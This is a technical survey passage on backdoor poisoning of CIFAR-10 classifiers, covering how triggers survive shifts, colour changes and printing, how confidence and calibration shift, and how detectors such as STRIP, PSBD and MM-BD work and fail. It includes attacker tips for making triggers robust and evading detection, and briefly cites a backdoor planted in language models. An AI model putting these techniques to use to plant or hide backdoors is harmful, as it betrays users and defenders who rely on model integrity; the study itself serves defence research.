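In all these experiments, the attacker used the same patch in training and at test time. In practice the two may differ, for example because software crops the image or the patch is photographed from another distance. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how much the patch can differ before the backdoor stops working.

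In one experiment, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 were trained on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black and grey pattern in the bottom right corner and a poisoning rate of 25%. The attack succeeded on 100% of test images when the pattern was in its original place, but on less than 50% when it was moved by two or three pixels. A sideways move of two pixels leaves only one column of the pattern inside its original square, and a move of three leaves none.

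The networks had learned the position so precisely partly because Li and colleagues added the pattern after randomly shifting the training images, so it was in exactly the same place in every poisoned image. Victims commonly use such shifts to improve accuracy. An attacker who only supplies data cannot add the pattern after the shifts, because the victim would shift the poisoned images and move the pattern with them.

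Random shifts also cut off patches at the edge. A common setting adds a 4-pixel border on each side and then crops a random 32×32 window. This keeps a 3×3 corner patch whole in 31% of crops and removes it completely in 40%. Wu and colleagues suspect that patches were cut off this way in some of their BadNets experiments, where the training loss was no lower on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the attack worked well at test time. Cropping may also explain part of the difference from the loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which came from training without random shifts.

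Wu and colleagues also moved the BadNets patch between corners at test time. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to patches in the bottom corners. They don't explain why, but random mirroring, a common step in training, would produce this result because it moves patches from left to right and not from top to bottom. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-100, which would fit this explanation only if they did not mirror those images.

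### Changing the patch's colour or strength

Some changes to a trigger's colour weaken a backdoor more than others. Li and colleagues kept their pattern in the same position and varied its grey value, originally 128, from 0 to 255. Darker greys sharply lowered the success rate, while brighter ones, up to white, had no effect.

The threshold unit from the previous section would behave in the same way. A brighter patch would still pass its threshold, but a darker one might not. The unit would not respond to a patch in the wrong place. However, one series of greys is weak evidence about changes of hue or shape, and Li and colleagues do not claim a general rule.

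Blended patterns give a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with one blending strength and tested them with others, from 0.01 to 0.4, where 1 would replace the image completely. A pattern usually still worked if it was stronger at test time than in training, but often failed if it was weaker. An attacker could therefore hide a faint pattern in the training data and use a more visible one later, as long as the network can learn the faint one. Backdoors were also less sensitive to differences between the two patterns when the poisoning rate was higher.

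### Training the backdoor to tolerate changes

Because the attack is sensitive to the patch's position, slightly altering every image before classifying it may be a simple defence. Li and colleagues tried mirroring images and shrinking them by 2 or 4 pixels, then placing the smaller image at a random position on a black 32×32 background. They also tested a countermeasure where the attacker randomly mirrors and shrinks the poisoned images during training. The table gives attack success in percent for VGG-19.

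| Attack | Unaltered | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, varied in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended, varied in training | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Label-consistent | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Label-consistent, varied in training | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

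Mirroring the images almost eliminated the BadNets and blended attacks, while lowering clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It had no effect on the label-consistent attack, whose trigger was symmetrical. Shrinking the images by 4 pixels worked against all three attacks, but it cut the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%.

The countermeasure defeated both defences. When testing it, Li and colleagues also mirrored and shrank the clean training images, because the network might otherwise have learned to treat the black border as a trigger. The label-consistent attack became more tolerant of the defences, but its success rate on unaltered images fell. It used the fewest poisoned images, a quarter of the target class or 2.5% of the training set, and the trigger was in a different place in each one.

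The same training also helped the attack work on photographs of printed images. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets classifier predicted the correct class for every picture they show, while the one trained with varied patches predicted "deer", the target class. They tested only a handful of pictures, too few to estimate a success rate. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), again found that the attack's success depends on the trigger's location and appearance at test time.

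## Measuring the change in prediction confidence

Attack success rate counts only which class wins. A trigger also changes the scores behind the prediction, even on images whose label stays the same. To measure this, a researcher runs one image through the network twice, without the trigger (x) and with it (x′), computes some quantity q from each output and subtracts:

Δq = q(x′) − q(x)

The answer depends heavily on the choice of q. The same trigger can appear to do almost nothing or almost everything.

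### Six quantities to compare

In the table, c is the image's true class, y is the target class, and zₖ and pₖ are the logit and probability of class k. Logarithms are natural.

| Quantity | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | maxₖ pₖ | Which class the network predicts |
| Target probability | p_y | Which class the network predicts when the target loses |
| True-class probability | p_c | Where the lost probability went |
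| Margin of class k | zₖ − max_{j≠k} zⱼ | Every class except k and its strongest rival |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | Which classes are likely and which are not |
| Cross-entropy loss | −log p_c | Which wrong class gained |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 10, about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally. Cross-entropy loss is the training loss from the section on poisoning, here always computed with the true class. It is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, so a drop in that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, a change of less than 0.01, adds 4.6 to the loss.

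The margin of the target class is positive exactly when the network predicts the target. If the margin starts at −4, the trigger succeeds on that image when it raises the margin by more than 4. The attack success rate is therefore the share of images on which the trigger raises the margin from negative to positive. The margin with the trigger present also measures by how much the attack succeeded or failed on each image.

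A researcher could instead record the target's raw logit, which Yang and colleagues tried as an alternative to the margin in one of their detectors. The raw logit is harder to interpret because only the differences between logits affect the output probabilities. Raising the airplane logit by 12 has the same effect as lowering the other nine by 12, so probabilities alone can't distinguish the two. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *MM-BD* that a backdoor does both, because overfitting to the repeated pattern boosts the target's logit and suppresses the rest.

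### A worked example

Suppose a network gives a plain ship image a logit of 9 for ship, 5 for airplane and 0 for each of the other eight classes. A strong trigger adds 12 to the airplane logit, and a weak patch adds 3. Neither changes any other logit.

| Quantity | Plain image | Strong trigger | Weak patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Ship | Airplane | Ship |
| Confidence | 0.981 | 0.9997 | 0.731 |
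| Target probability (airplane) | 0.018 | 0.9997 | 0.269 |
| True-class probability (ship) | 0.981 | 0.0003 | 0.731 |
| Margin of airplane | −4 | 8 | −1 |
| Entropy | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.589 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.019 | 8.000 | 0.314 |

The strong trigger raises confidence by only 0.019, because the network already gave one class nearly all the probability and the trigger shifts it to the target class, whose probability rises by 0.98. Entropy falls, so someone who looked only at entropy would conclude that the trigger made the image easier to classify.

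The weak patch fails to change the label, so it counts the same toward the attack success rate as a patch with no effect. But it cuts confidence by a quarter and brings the airplane logit within one point of the ship logit. The same patch would have changed the label of an image whose margin started at −2 instead of −4.

Some attacks change a model's confidence but not its predicted label, so an experiment that records only labels would miss them. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) altered images so that classifiers kept their predicted labels but became far too confident, far too unsure or randomly confident. A few queries were enough to seriously skew confidence in both convolutional and attention-based networks. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) planted a backdoor in language models answering multiple-choice questions. Its training loss pushes the probabilities towards an even spread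 when the trigger is present, while a separate term keeps the original answer the most probable.

### How far a trigger has to move the logits

A short calculation gives a minimum for the shift. Suppose the network leads with the right label by at least τ logits on a plain ship, and leads with "airplane" by at least τ on the same ship with the trigger. Then:

- without the trigger, z_ship − z_airplane ≥ τ
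- with the trigger, z_airplane − z_ship ≥ τ

Going from one to the other changes the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. In the example, τ is 4, so the minimum change is 8, and the actual change is 12.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues derive this for a linear classifier and a trigger that adds fixed values to the pixels. The trigger's contribution is then the same for every image, so the pattern alone must favour the target over the source class by at least 2τ. The arithmetic for a single pair holds for any network, but in a deep network the size of the shift can differ between images, so many pairs must be measured to find out how much it varies.

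For their own statistic, they start from random pixels and search all possible inputs for the one that gives each class its largest margin. They do not compare the same image with and without the trigger. The largest margin shows how strongly the network can favour a class, but the search may end at an input that looks like neither a photograph nor the trigger.

### Saturation

The example used modest logits, but real CIFAR-10 networks are often much more confident, which leaves little room for probabilities to change. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, July 2026), a paper on stopping people from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports that a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 had a median top probability above 0.99999. The median combined probability of the other nine classes was less than one in a million.

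The same network's margins, meaning the top class's lead over the runner-up, varied widely. The table gives the margin at three points in the distribution. The confidence column is calculated from the margin, assuming the other eight classes have negligible probability.

| Percentile of images | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3.9 | 0.980 |
| 50th | 14.4 | 0.9999994 |
| 90th | 21.0 | 0.9999999992 |

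Between the median and the 90th percentile, the margin grows by 6.6 while confidence grows by less than a millionth. A patch that lowered an image's margin from 21.0 to 14.4 would therefore change the logits substantially without visibly changing confidence. Rounding can erase even the difference in the last column, because networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which round a probability to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17.

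Training with cross-entropy loss encourages large margins. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. The loss approaches 0 but never reaches it, so larger margins always lower it further. The same applies to poisoned images, which are labelled as the target class. If an image of a ship started with a margin in favour of ship equal to this network's median, and the trigger gave it an equally large margin in favour of the target class, the difference between the two logits would have changed by nearly 29.

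Saturation also distorts comparisons between images. A patch that reduces the margin by 3 lowers confidence from 0.980 to about 0.71 on an image at the 10th percentile, but lowers it by only about 0.00001 on the median image. In a plot of confidence, the patch would appear to affect some images and not others, even though the logits shifted by the same amount in both. Only 2.4% of the images in Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 test had margins below 1, so most of a weak patch's effect on such a network would not appear in its labels or probabilities.

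Margins are hard to compare between networks because their scale depends on the network and its training. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with differential privacy, a method that clips gradients and adds noise to limit what a network can learn from any one image. The largest margin they could find for each class was much smaller than in ordinarily trained networks, although the attack still succeeded 87.61% of the time. Clean accuracy was only 58.06%. A shift of 5 logits may therefore be large in one network and small in another. Dividing the shift by the network's median margin on plain images, or reporting both, makes shifts easier to compare.

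### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test set can check this for every value of p, so researchers group predictions into bins. With 15 equal bins, for example, the top one holds every prediction with a confidence above 93.3%. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

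ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of images in bin m, n is the total number of images, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. If 8,000 of 10,000 images fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 95%, that bin contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were more overconfident than older and smaller ones. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse calibration. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse.

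Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The owner picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out images (5,000 for CIFAR-10), without retraining the network. Changing T doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predictions stay the same. The table shows ECE in percent on CIFAR-10.

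| Network | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 4.12 | 0.60 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 4.52 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet-40 | 3.28 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 3.02 | 0.93 |

Temperature also changes the size of a measured confidence shift. At T = 2, the plain ship in the worked example has a confidence of 0.817 and the ship with the strong trigger has 0.980. The increase is 0.164 instead of 0.019, although the images and weights are the same. The shift in the airplane margin halves from 12 to 6. Two studies of the same trigger can therefore report very different confidence changes if only one rescaled the logits.

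### Calibration on clean images and on triggered ones

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution, but triggered images come from a different one. An owner who doesn't know about the backdoor will choose T using ordinary photographs, so T won't be fitted to the network's response to the square.

Suppose temperature scaling has made a backdoored network perfectly calibrated on clean images. The network then labels 100 triggered images of ships "airplane" with a confidence of 0.98. Accuracy on these images is zero, so their ECE is 98%. Temperature scaling cannot correct any of the labels. A much larger T would lower the confidence of the wrong predictions, but it would also make the confidence on clean images far too low.

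Triggered images need a separate calibration figure because a single ECE for a mixed test set can hide the problem. Adding 100 such ships to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would raise the ECE of the scaled ResNet-110 from 0.83% to at most about 1.8%, which is still lower than the same network's 4.6% before scaling.

Experiments on other kinds of changed input are consistent with this reasoning. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test images differed from the training images. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) measured ECE in models that choose actions after reading pages, some of which an attacker had tampered with. Low calibration error on clean pages did not carry over to tampered ones. Across eight combinations of model and attack, ECE on tampered pages ranged from 6.90% to 52.82% and exceeded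 38% in six of them. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting answers did not reliably remove the errors. These models are not image classifiers, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on CIFAR-10.

### DTInspector's comparison of training images

In *Confidence Matters* (2022), Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that an effective backdoor usually needs the network to be highly confident about the poisoned training images. They built a detector called DTInspector on this idea.

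Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-10. They trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, used a 4×4 square in the lower right corner as a BadNets trigger, and varied the poisoning rate. When the attack success rate reached 85%, the poisoned training images had an average confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the clean training images of the target class. The paper describes this 0.03 difference as 3.3% higher, which is a relative figure. As the poisoning rate rose, confidence increased on the poisoned images and stayed about the same on the clean ones. Four other attacks showed the same pattern.

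This result compares two groups of training images, such as real airplanes and patched ships, frogs and trucks. It does not measure how adding the patch changes the network's confidence on a given test image. That confidence could even fall without contradicting the published averages. For example, the network might correctly classify a ship with a confidence of 0.98, then classify the same ship with the patch as an airplane with a confidence of 0.95.

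The groups also differ in more than the trigger. Many real airplanes are hard to classify for a network with 85% clean accuracy, so a gap of 0.03 could simply mean that the square is easier to recognise than an airplane. That would agree with the faster fall in loss on poisoned images described earlier, but the gap is a poor measure of how much the trigger shifts confidence. The network was also trained on all of these images, so it may be more confident on them than on new images of either kind.

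### The theoretical argument

Wang, Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let g be the clean classifier and g_a the backdoored one, and let R be the expected loss on clean data with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ:

R(g_a) − R(g) ≤ A + 2 Σ_z a_z Σₓ | ℓ(g(x), z) − ℓ(g_a(x), y) |

A stands for terms that depend on δ, the sample size and the flexibility of the network. The term a_z is the share of class z that the attacker poisons, and the inner sum runs over those poisoned images. The expression inside the bars is the difference between the clean classifier's loss for the original label and the backdoored classifier's loss for the target label. The paper treats a larger left-hand side as a sign that the attack may succeed more often. It concludes that a highly effective backdoor is less likely if the two losses are close and the attacker poisons few images.

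The argument fails because the left-hand side of the inequality measures the extra loss on clean data, not attack success. A good backdoor keeps that loss near zero. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a large right-hand side does not show that the left-hand side is large.

Another difficulty is that, in the worked example, the formula's two losses are close when the attack succeeds and far apart when it fails, which is the reverse of the paper's reading. The clean classifier's loss on the ship is 0.019. If the trigger works, the loss for "airplane" is about 0.0003, a difference of 0.019. If the trigger has no effect, the loss for "airplane" is 4.02, a difference of 4.00.

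The derivation also assumes that the trigger is small enough to ignore. Without the trigger, the network cannot distinguish a poisoned ship image from an ordinary one. If 1% of ship images are labelled "airplane", the network minimises its loss by giving every ship image a 1% probability of being an airplane, so the derivation no longer describes a backdoor.

A network that only slightly favours the target class on its poisoned training images has little margin for error when the trigger appears on a new image. Learning the target class with high confidence should therefore help an attack, but it may not be necessary. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) proposes an attack that aims for a target-class probability only slightly above 0.5. The attacker relabels each poisoned image as the target class with a probability that depends on how closely it resembles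 that class, for example 60% if it looks very different and 20% if it is already similar. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs, so the network should learn to give the target class a moderate probability when the trigger is present.

An attacker can then plant several such patterns and use them together at test time. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested a label-smoothed attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on 97.03% of images at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. No single pattern had to produce high confidence alone. This weakens the claim behind DTInspector but does not quite refute it, because a network can still memorise the labels of individual training images and become confident about them.

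### The DTInspector detector

DTInspector needs the training data and the model but no extra clean images. For each class it works as follows:

1. Sort the training images that the network assigns to the class by confidence, and take the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.
2. Optimise a small patch that makes the network give most of the 50 high-confidence images some other label.
3. Paste this patch onto the 50 low-confidence images and record the share whose label changes, called the transfer ratio.
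4. Compare the ratios of all the classes, and flag the model if one of them is unusually low.

In the target class, most high-confidence images should be poisoned ones. The easiest way to change their labels is to cover the trigger, but covering a corner does not change the label of a low-confidence photograph of a real airplane, so the transfer ratio is low. In other classes, the images have no trigger to cover, so the optimisation has to find a patch that disrupts classification in general, which also works on low-confidence images.

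DTInspector was correct for all five attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and dataset. With BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, it still worked when the trigger was 22×22 pixels, or 47% of the image. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that looks for unusually small triggers, missed triggers of 13×13 pixels or larger. However, Wang, Yao and colleagues report a result for only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate DTInspector's false alarm rate.

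They also lowered the poisoning rate to see when detection would fail.

| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Attack success | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00% | 1,500 | 96.34% | Yes |
| 0.10% | 50 | 77.71% | Yes |
| 0.07% | 35 | 72.25% | Yes |
| 0.06% | 30 | 66.37% | No |
| 0.05% | 25 | 57.35% | No |

The paper takes this as support for its main idea, because the detector failed only once the attack had become less effective. The number of poisoned images may matter as much as the classifier's confidence in them. If the whole dataset contains 30 poisoned images, at least 20 of the 50 high-confidence images must be clean, and for detection the patch has to change many of those labels too. An attack that succeeds with very few poisoned images could therefore escape detection. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that an effective backdoor needs hundreds or thousands of poisoned images, but 50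 were enough for Yang and colleagues' 3×3 patch.

### A protocol for paired measurements

Few, if any, published studies measure these quantities on the same set of CIFAR-10 test images with and without a trigger patch. Brown and colleagues' example of a banana classified as a toaster is a single pair of images. Abad, Franch and colleagues came closer by tracking the mean target-class probability of 100 clean images, but they shifted the images' internal features in the trigger's direction instead of pasting the trigger square onto the images. Detection studies mostly use other quantities. *MM-BD* searches for the largest possible margin, and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random feature values into the last part of the network and averages the probability of each class.

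A researcher can measure the change by running the network on each of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images from outside the target class, with and without the trigger, and saving all ten logits at full precision. These logits are enough to calculate every quantity in this section at any temperature. Images that the network misclassifies without the trigger belong in a separate group, because their margins differ from those of correctly classified images before the trigger is added.

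The same images then go through a clean classifier with the same design and training settings. Subtracting its shift from the backdoored classifier's separates the effect of the poisoning from the effect of the pattern:

effect of the backdoor = Δm_backdoored − Δm_clean

Here Δm is the change in the target class's margin. If the square raises the airplane margin by 12 in the backdoored network and by 0.3 in the clean one, poisoning accounts for 11.7 of the 12, provided the two networks have margins of similar scale.

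A plain corner patch should barely change a clean network's output. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) classes the BadNets checkerboard as a neutral trigger for this reason, and *PSBD* (2024) found that a clean CIFAR-10 classifier responds to triggered images much as it does to slightly perturbed ordinary images.

Some triggers also cause a clean model to misclassify images. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) optimised a trigger for a backdoor attack, and a clean model gave the target class by far the highest score on the triggered images.

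An inert patch of the same size, in the same place, controls for what the trigger covers up. If a plain grey square lowers the ship logit by 0.5 in the backdoored network, about that much of the trigger's effect may come from hiding the corner. The patch needs to be chosen carefully, because a backdoor can also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, such as the brighter greys in Li and colleagues' tests. The patch's attack success rate should be reported alongside its effect on the margin, as evidence that it is inert.

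Successful and failed attacks also need separate averages. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of airplane to 0.9997 on 8,800 of the 9,000 images and has no effect on the other 200, where it stays at 0.018. The average over all 9,000 images is 0.978, although no image has that probability.

Averaging the change in confidence over successful attacks alone can also mislead when comparing two triggers. A weak trigger succeeds mainly on images that were already close to the target class, so its average covers different images from a strong trigger's. A fair comparison uses all the images, or only those on which both triggers succeeded. A histogram of the change, or at least its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, shows whether a trigger changes confidence by a similar amount on every image or by a large amount on a few.

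Finally, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure on several networks trained from different random starting weights, because testing nine thousand images on one network gives a precise result for that network but doesn't show how much another would differ. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained groups of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers for each kind of trigger. For a BadNets patch added to images from all other classes, attack success averaged 99.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. For a single-pixel trigger with one source class, it averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. One network might therefore be enough to estimate the patch's success rate, but not the single pixel's. Nobody has shown that confidence shifts are as stable as success rates, even for the patch.

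## Detecting triggered images and models from their confidence

A trigger can still determine the prediction when most of the image is hidden, whereas an ordinary prediction depends on the object and may change when the object is obscured. Several detectors use this difference by perturbing the image or the network and measuring how stable the prediction is. STRIP, SCALE-UP and PSBD score each image separately, while DTInspector, from the previous section, compares groups of training images.

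### Blending the image with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed a check that runs on each image while the classifier is in use. It needs the network's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the weights or the training data. For an incoming image, the defender follows three steps:

1. Blend the image with each of N clean images picked at random, usually 100.
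2. Run the network on every blend and compute the entropy of its output.
3. Average the entropies, and flag the image as triggered if the average is at or below a chosen boundary.

The entropy formula is the same as in the previous section, but with base-2 logarithms, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 and an even split between ten has an entropy of 3.32.

In an invented example with three blends, the network gives each blend of the triggered ship image a 99.9% probability of "airplane" and the remaining 0.1% to one other class.

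| Blended with | Output for plain ship | Entropy | Output for ship with white square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Ship 50%, frog 50% | 1.000 | Airplane 99.9% | 0.011 |
| Truck | Ship 80%, truck 20% | 0.722 | Airplane 99.9% | 0.011 |
| Bird | Bird 90%, ship 10% | 0.469 | Airplane 99.9% | 0.011 |
| Average | | 0.730 | | 0.011 |

With a boundary of 0.28, the plain ship passes and STRIP flags the ship with the square.

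The score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether the blends all get the same label, although Gao and colleagues describe their method as measuring how much the predicted classes vary. If the network had labelled the plain ship's blends "frog", "truck" and "bird", each with 99.9% confidence, the average would again be 0.011, and STRIP would flag a clean image even though its label had changed every time. STRIP therefore works only if the network is usually unsure about blended photographs and the trigger still works when another image shows through it.

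The defender has no triggered images, so he sets the boundary from clean ones. He computes an entropy score for each, assumes the scores are normally distributed, and picks the value below which a chosen share, such as 1%, should fall. That share is the false-positive rate he accepts. For one CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues found a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the 1% boundary at 0.28. The assumption of normality fails at the extremes. In one test on handwritten digits, the lowest false-positive rate gave a negative boundary, although entropy can't be negative.

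*STRIP* tested a network with eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of two triggers, one small and one large. Both attacks succeeded on every triggered image, and STRIP missed none of these images at false-positive settings of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. For the small trigger, the highest score of any triggered image was about 0.000000008, and the lowest of any clean image was 0.029. *STRIP* also claims that on CIFAR-10 the method can catch every triggered image without flagging any clean ones. A defender could get this result on his own clean images by setting the boundary at their lowest score, but a new clean image might score lower.

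The gap was much smaller when the trigger was a cartoon picture blended over the whole image. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score was 0.0035. The right boundary therefore depends on the network and the trigger. Running time is less of a problem, since ten blends were enough on traffic signs and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

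STRIP works poorly when the trigger affects only some classes. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier, which then labelled 98.20% of triggered images from seven classes as horses, but only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. Blending a triggered cat with another photograph hides the cat and adds a new object, so the trigger may stop working and the entropy rises. Triggered images still had lower entropy than clean ones overall, but Gao and colleagues concede that a defender without triggered examples probably couldn't use the difference.

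### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP, which Junfeng Guo and co-workers proposed in 2023, needs only the image being tested. The defender makes several brightened copies, each with every pixel value multiplied by a different factor, such as 2 or 3, and runs the network on each copy. SCALE-UP flags the image if the share of copies that keep the original image's predicted label is above a threshold. It uses only predicted labels, so it also works when the network's owner hides the probabilities.

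Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns a grey-blue water pixel (40, 90, 140) into (120, 255, 255), because 255 is the maximum value. Black and white pixels don't change, so a white square or a black-and-white checkerboard stays the same while the photograph around it loses detail. The colours in a random-colour patch can change, for example from (60, 200, 30) to (180, 255, 90), and the network may or may not respond to the new shade.

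The method also relies on brightening to change the predicted label of a clean image. *PSBD* argues that the features of clean images can survive brightening too. A dark photograph of a truck may even become easier to recognise. In tests with a 3×3 checkerboard in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, SCALE-UP found every poisoned training image but also flagged about a fifth of the clean ones.

### Switching off part of the network

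PSBD tries to find poisoned images in a training set by perturbing the network instead of the images. The defender first trains a network on the suspicious data, then classifies the training images with dropout left on. Dropout randomly switches off units and is normally used only during training.

For each image, let c be the class that the network predicts without dropout. The score is the fall in that class's probability, averaged over k passes with dropout:

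s(x) = p_c(x) − (1/k)·Σᵢ p_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

Here p_c⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability of class c in pass i, and k is 3 in the paper's first experiments. Suppose the model classifies an image of a ship without the trigger correctly, with a confidence of 0.98, and the probability of "ship" in three passes is 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.15, so the score is 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. If the model gives a ship image with the trigger a 0.99 probability of "airplane", and that probability averages 0.97 over the passes, the score is only 0.02.

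PSBD flags images whose scores fall below a threshold, which is the 25th percentile of the scores of additional clean images that need no labels. For CIFAR-10, *PSBD* used 2,500 of these images. The defender also uses them to choose a dropout rate at which about 80% of their predictions change and the whole training set behaves as differently from them as possible. For a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and a 10% poisoning rate, the chosen dropout rate was 0.7, so the dropout layers switched off most of their units.

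At that dropout rate, almost no triggered images changed label. Clean images changed label in about 80% of passes, nearly always to the target class. *PSBD* attributes this to "neuron bias", the idea that training biases some paths in the network towards one class, and the network predicts that class when dropout removes the evidence for the others. As support, the paper reports that the last convolutional layer's outputs for a clean image and for the same image with the trigger were very different without dropout but almost identical with it.

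If this is right, the triggered ship keeps its airplane label partly because the damaged network classifies most images as airplanes. Real airplanes would keep their label for the same reason and get low scores, which could account for many of the false positives, since airplanes make up about a tenth of the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the method still worked even though clean images mostly moved to classes other than the target, so the strength of the trigger must also matter.

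In a clean CIFAR-10 network, about 60% of the training images whose predicted label changed under dropout were classified as cats, so a shift towards one class is not evidence of a backdoor.

### What the false positives cost

*PSBD* ran all three methods on CIFAR-10 training sets with the 3×3 checkerboard. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Poisoned images found (10% poisoning) | Clean images flagged (10% poisoning) | Poisoned images found (5% poisoning) | Clean images flagged (5% poisoning) |
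|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 100.0 | 11.3 | 100.0 | 11.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 | 20.5 | 100.0 | 19.9 |
| PSBD | 100.0 | 10.4 | 97.9 | 15.8 |

STRIP's false-positive rate is ten times the 1% that Gao and colleagues used. The detection boundary is probably the reason, because the rate stayed between 7% and 12% for all seven attacks in the 10% comparison. A defender could lower the rate but might then miss more poisoned images.

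At these rates, many of the flagged images are clean. With a 10% poisoning rate, a CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 poisoned images and 45,000 clean ones. PSBD finds all 5,000 but also flags about 4,700 clean images. At a 5% poisoning rate, it finds about 2,450 poisoned images and flags 7,500 clean ones, so three quarters of the flagged images are clean. If the attacker poisons only 50 images, which was enough for Yang and colleagues' patch, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate will flag about 5,000 clean images even if it finds all 50.

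Deleting the flagged images removes a tenth or more of the dataset, which may be acceptable. A defender can't conclude from the flags that anyone poisoned the dataset, because a clean one would also produce thousands of them. In live use, STRIP set to a 1% false rejection rate would reject about 100 of every 10,000 clean images.

### Searching a model for an abnormal margin

Someone who receives only a trained network has no suspicious images to test, so MM-BD, the detector by Wang, Xiang and colleagues from the previous section, searches for the input that gives each class its largest margin. On CIFAR-10 this produces ten margins. If the largest is a statistical outlier compared with the others, the detector flags the network and identifies the class with that margin as the target. It needs access to the network's weights but no images.

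The method assumes that only a backdoor can produce such a margin. Yang and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. First, if the attacker poisons very few images, the trigger's effect may be too weak to stand out. Second, some classes look so different from the others that they reach large margins without a trigger. Such a class causes a false alarm in a clean network, and in a backdoored network its margin can be close to the target class's, so that neither is an outlier.

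Class subspace orthogonalization, a remedy proposed in December 2025, keeps the search from using a class's ordinary features, such as wings and sky. A target class gets its margin partly from these features and partly from the trigger, while the other classes have only their ordinary features. With those features excluded, most of the margin should disappear for every class except the target.

As a small linear example, suppose each input is a vector of three numbers, each logit is a weighted sum of them, and the search may try any vector of length 1. Frog images use only the first number, airplane images use only the second, and the trigger uses the third. The frog weights are (6, 0, 0) and the airplane weights are (0, 4, 3). The largest logit the search can reach is the length of the weight vector, which is 6 for frog and 5 for airplane, so frog looks more suspicious. If the input must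 instead be at right angles to the class's own clean images, the frog search can't use the first number and reaches 0. The airplane search can't use the second number but still reaches 3 through the trigger, so airplane looks more suspicious.

Yang and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers whose weights are combinations of the training images. For a deep network they use an approximation with two steps. They take ten clean images of each class and learn a mask v over the features of the last convolutional layer. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and the features it removes should not be. The search for class t then maximises:

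z_t − max_{k≠t} z_k − λ·C_t(x)

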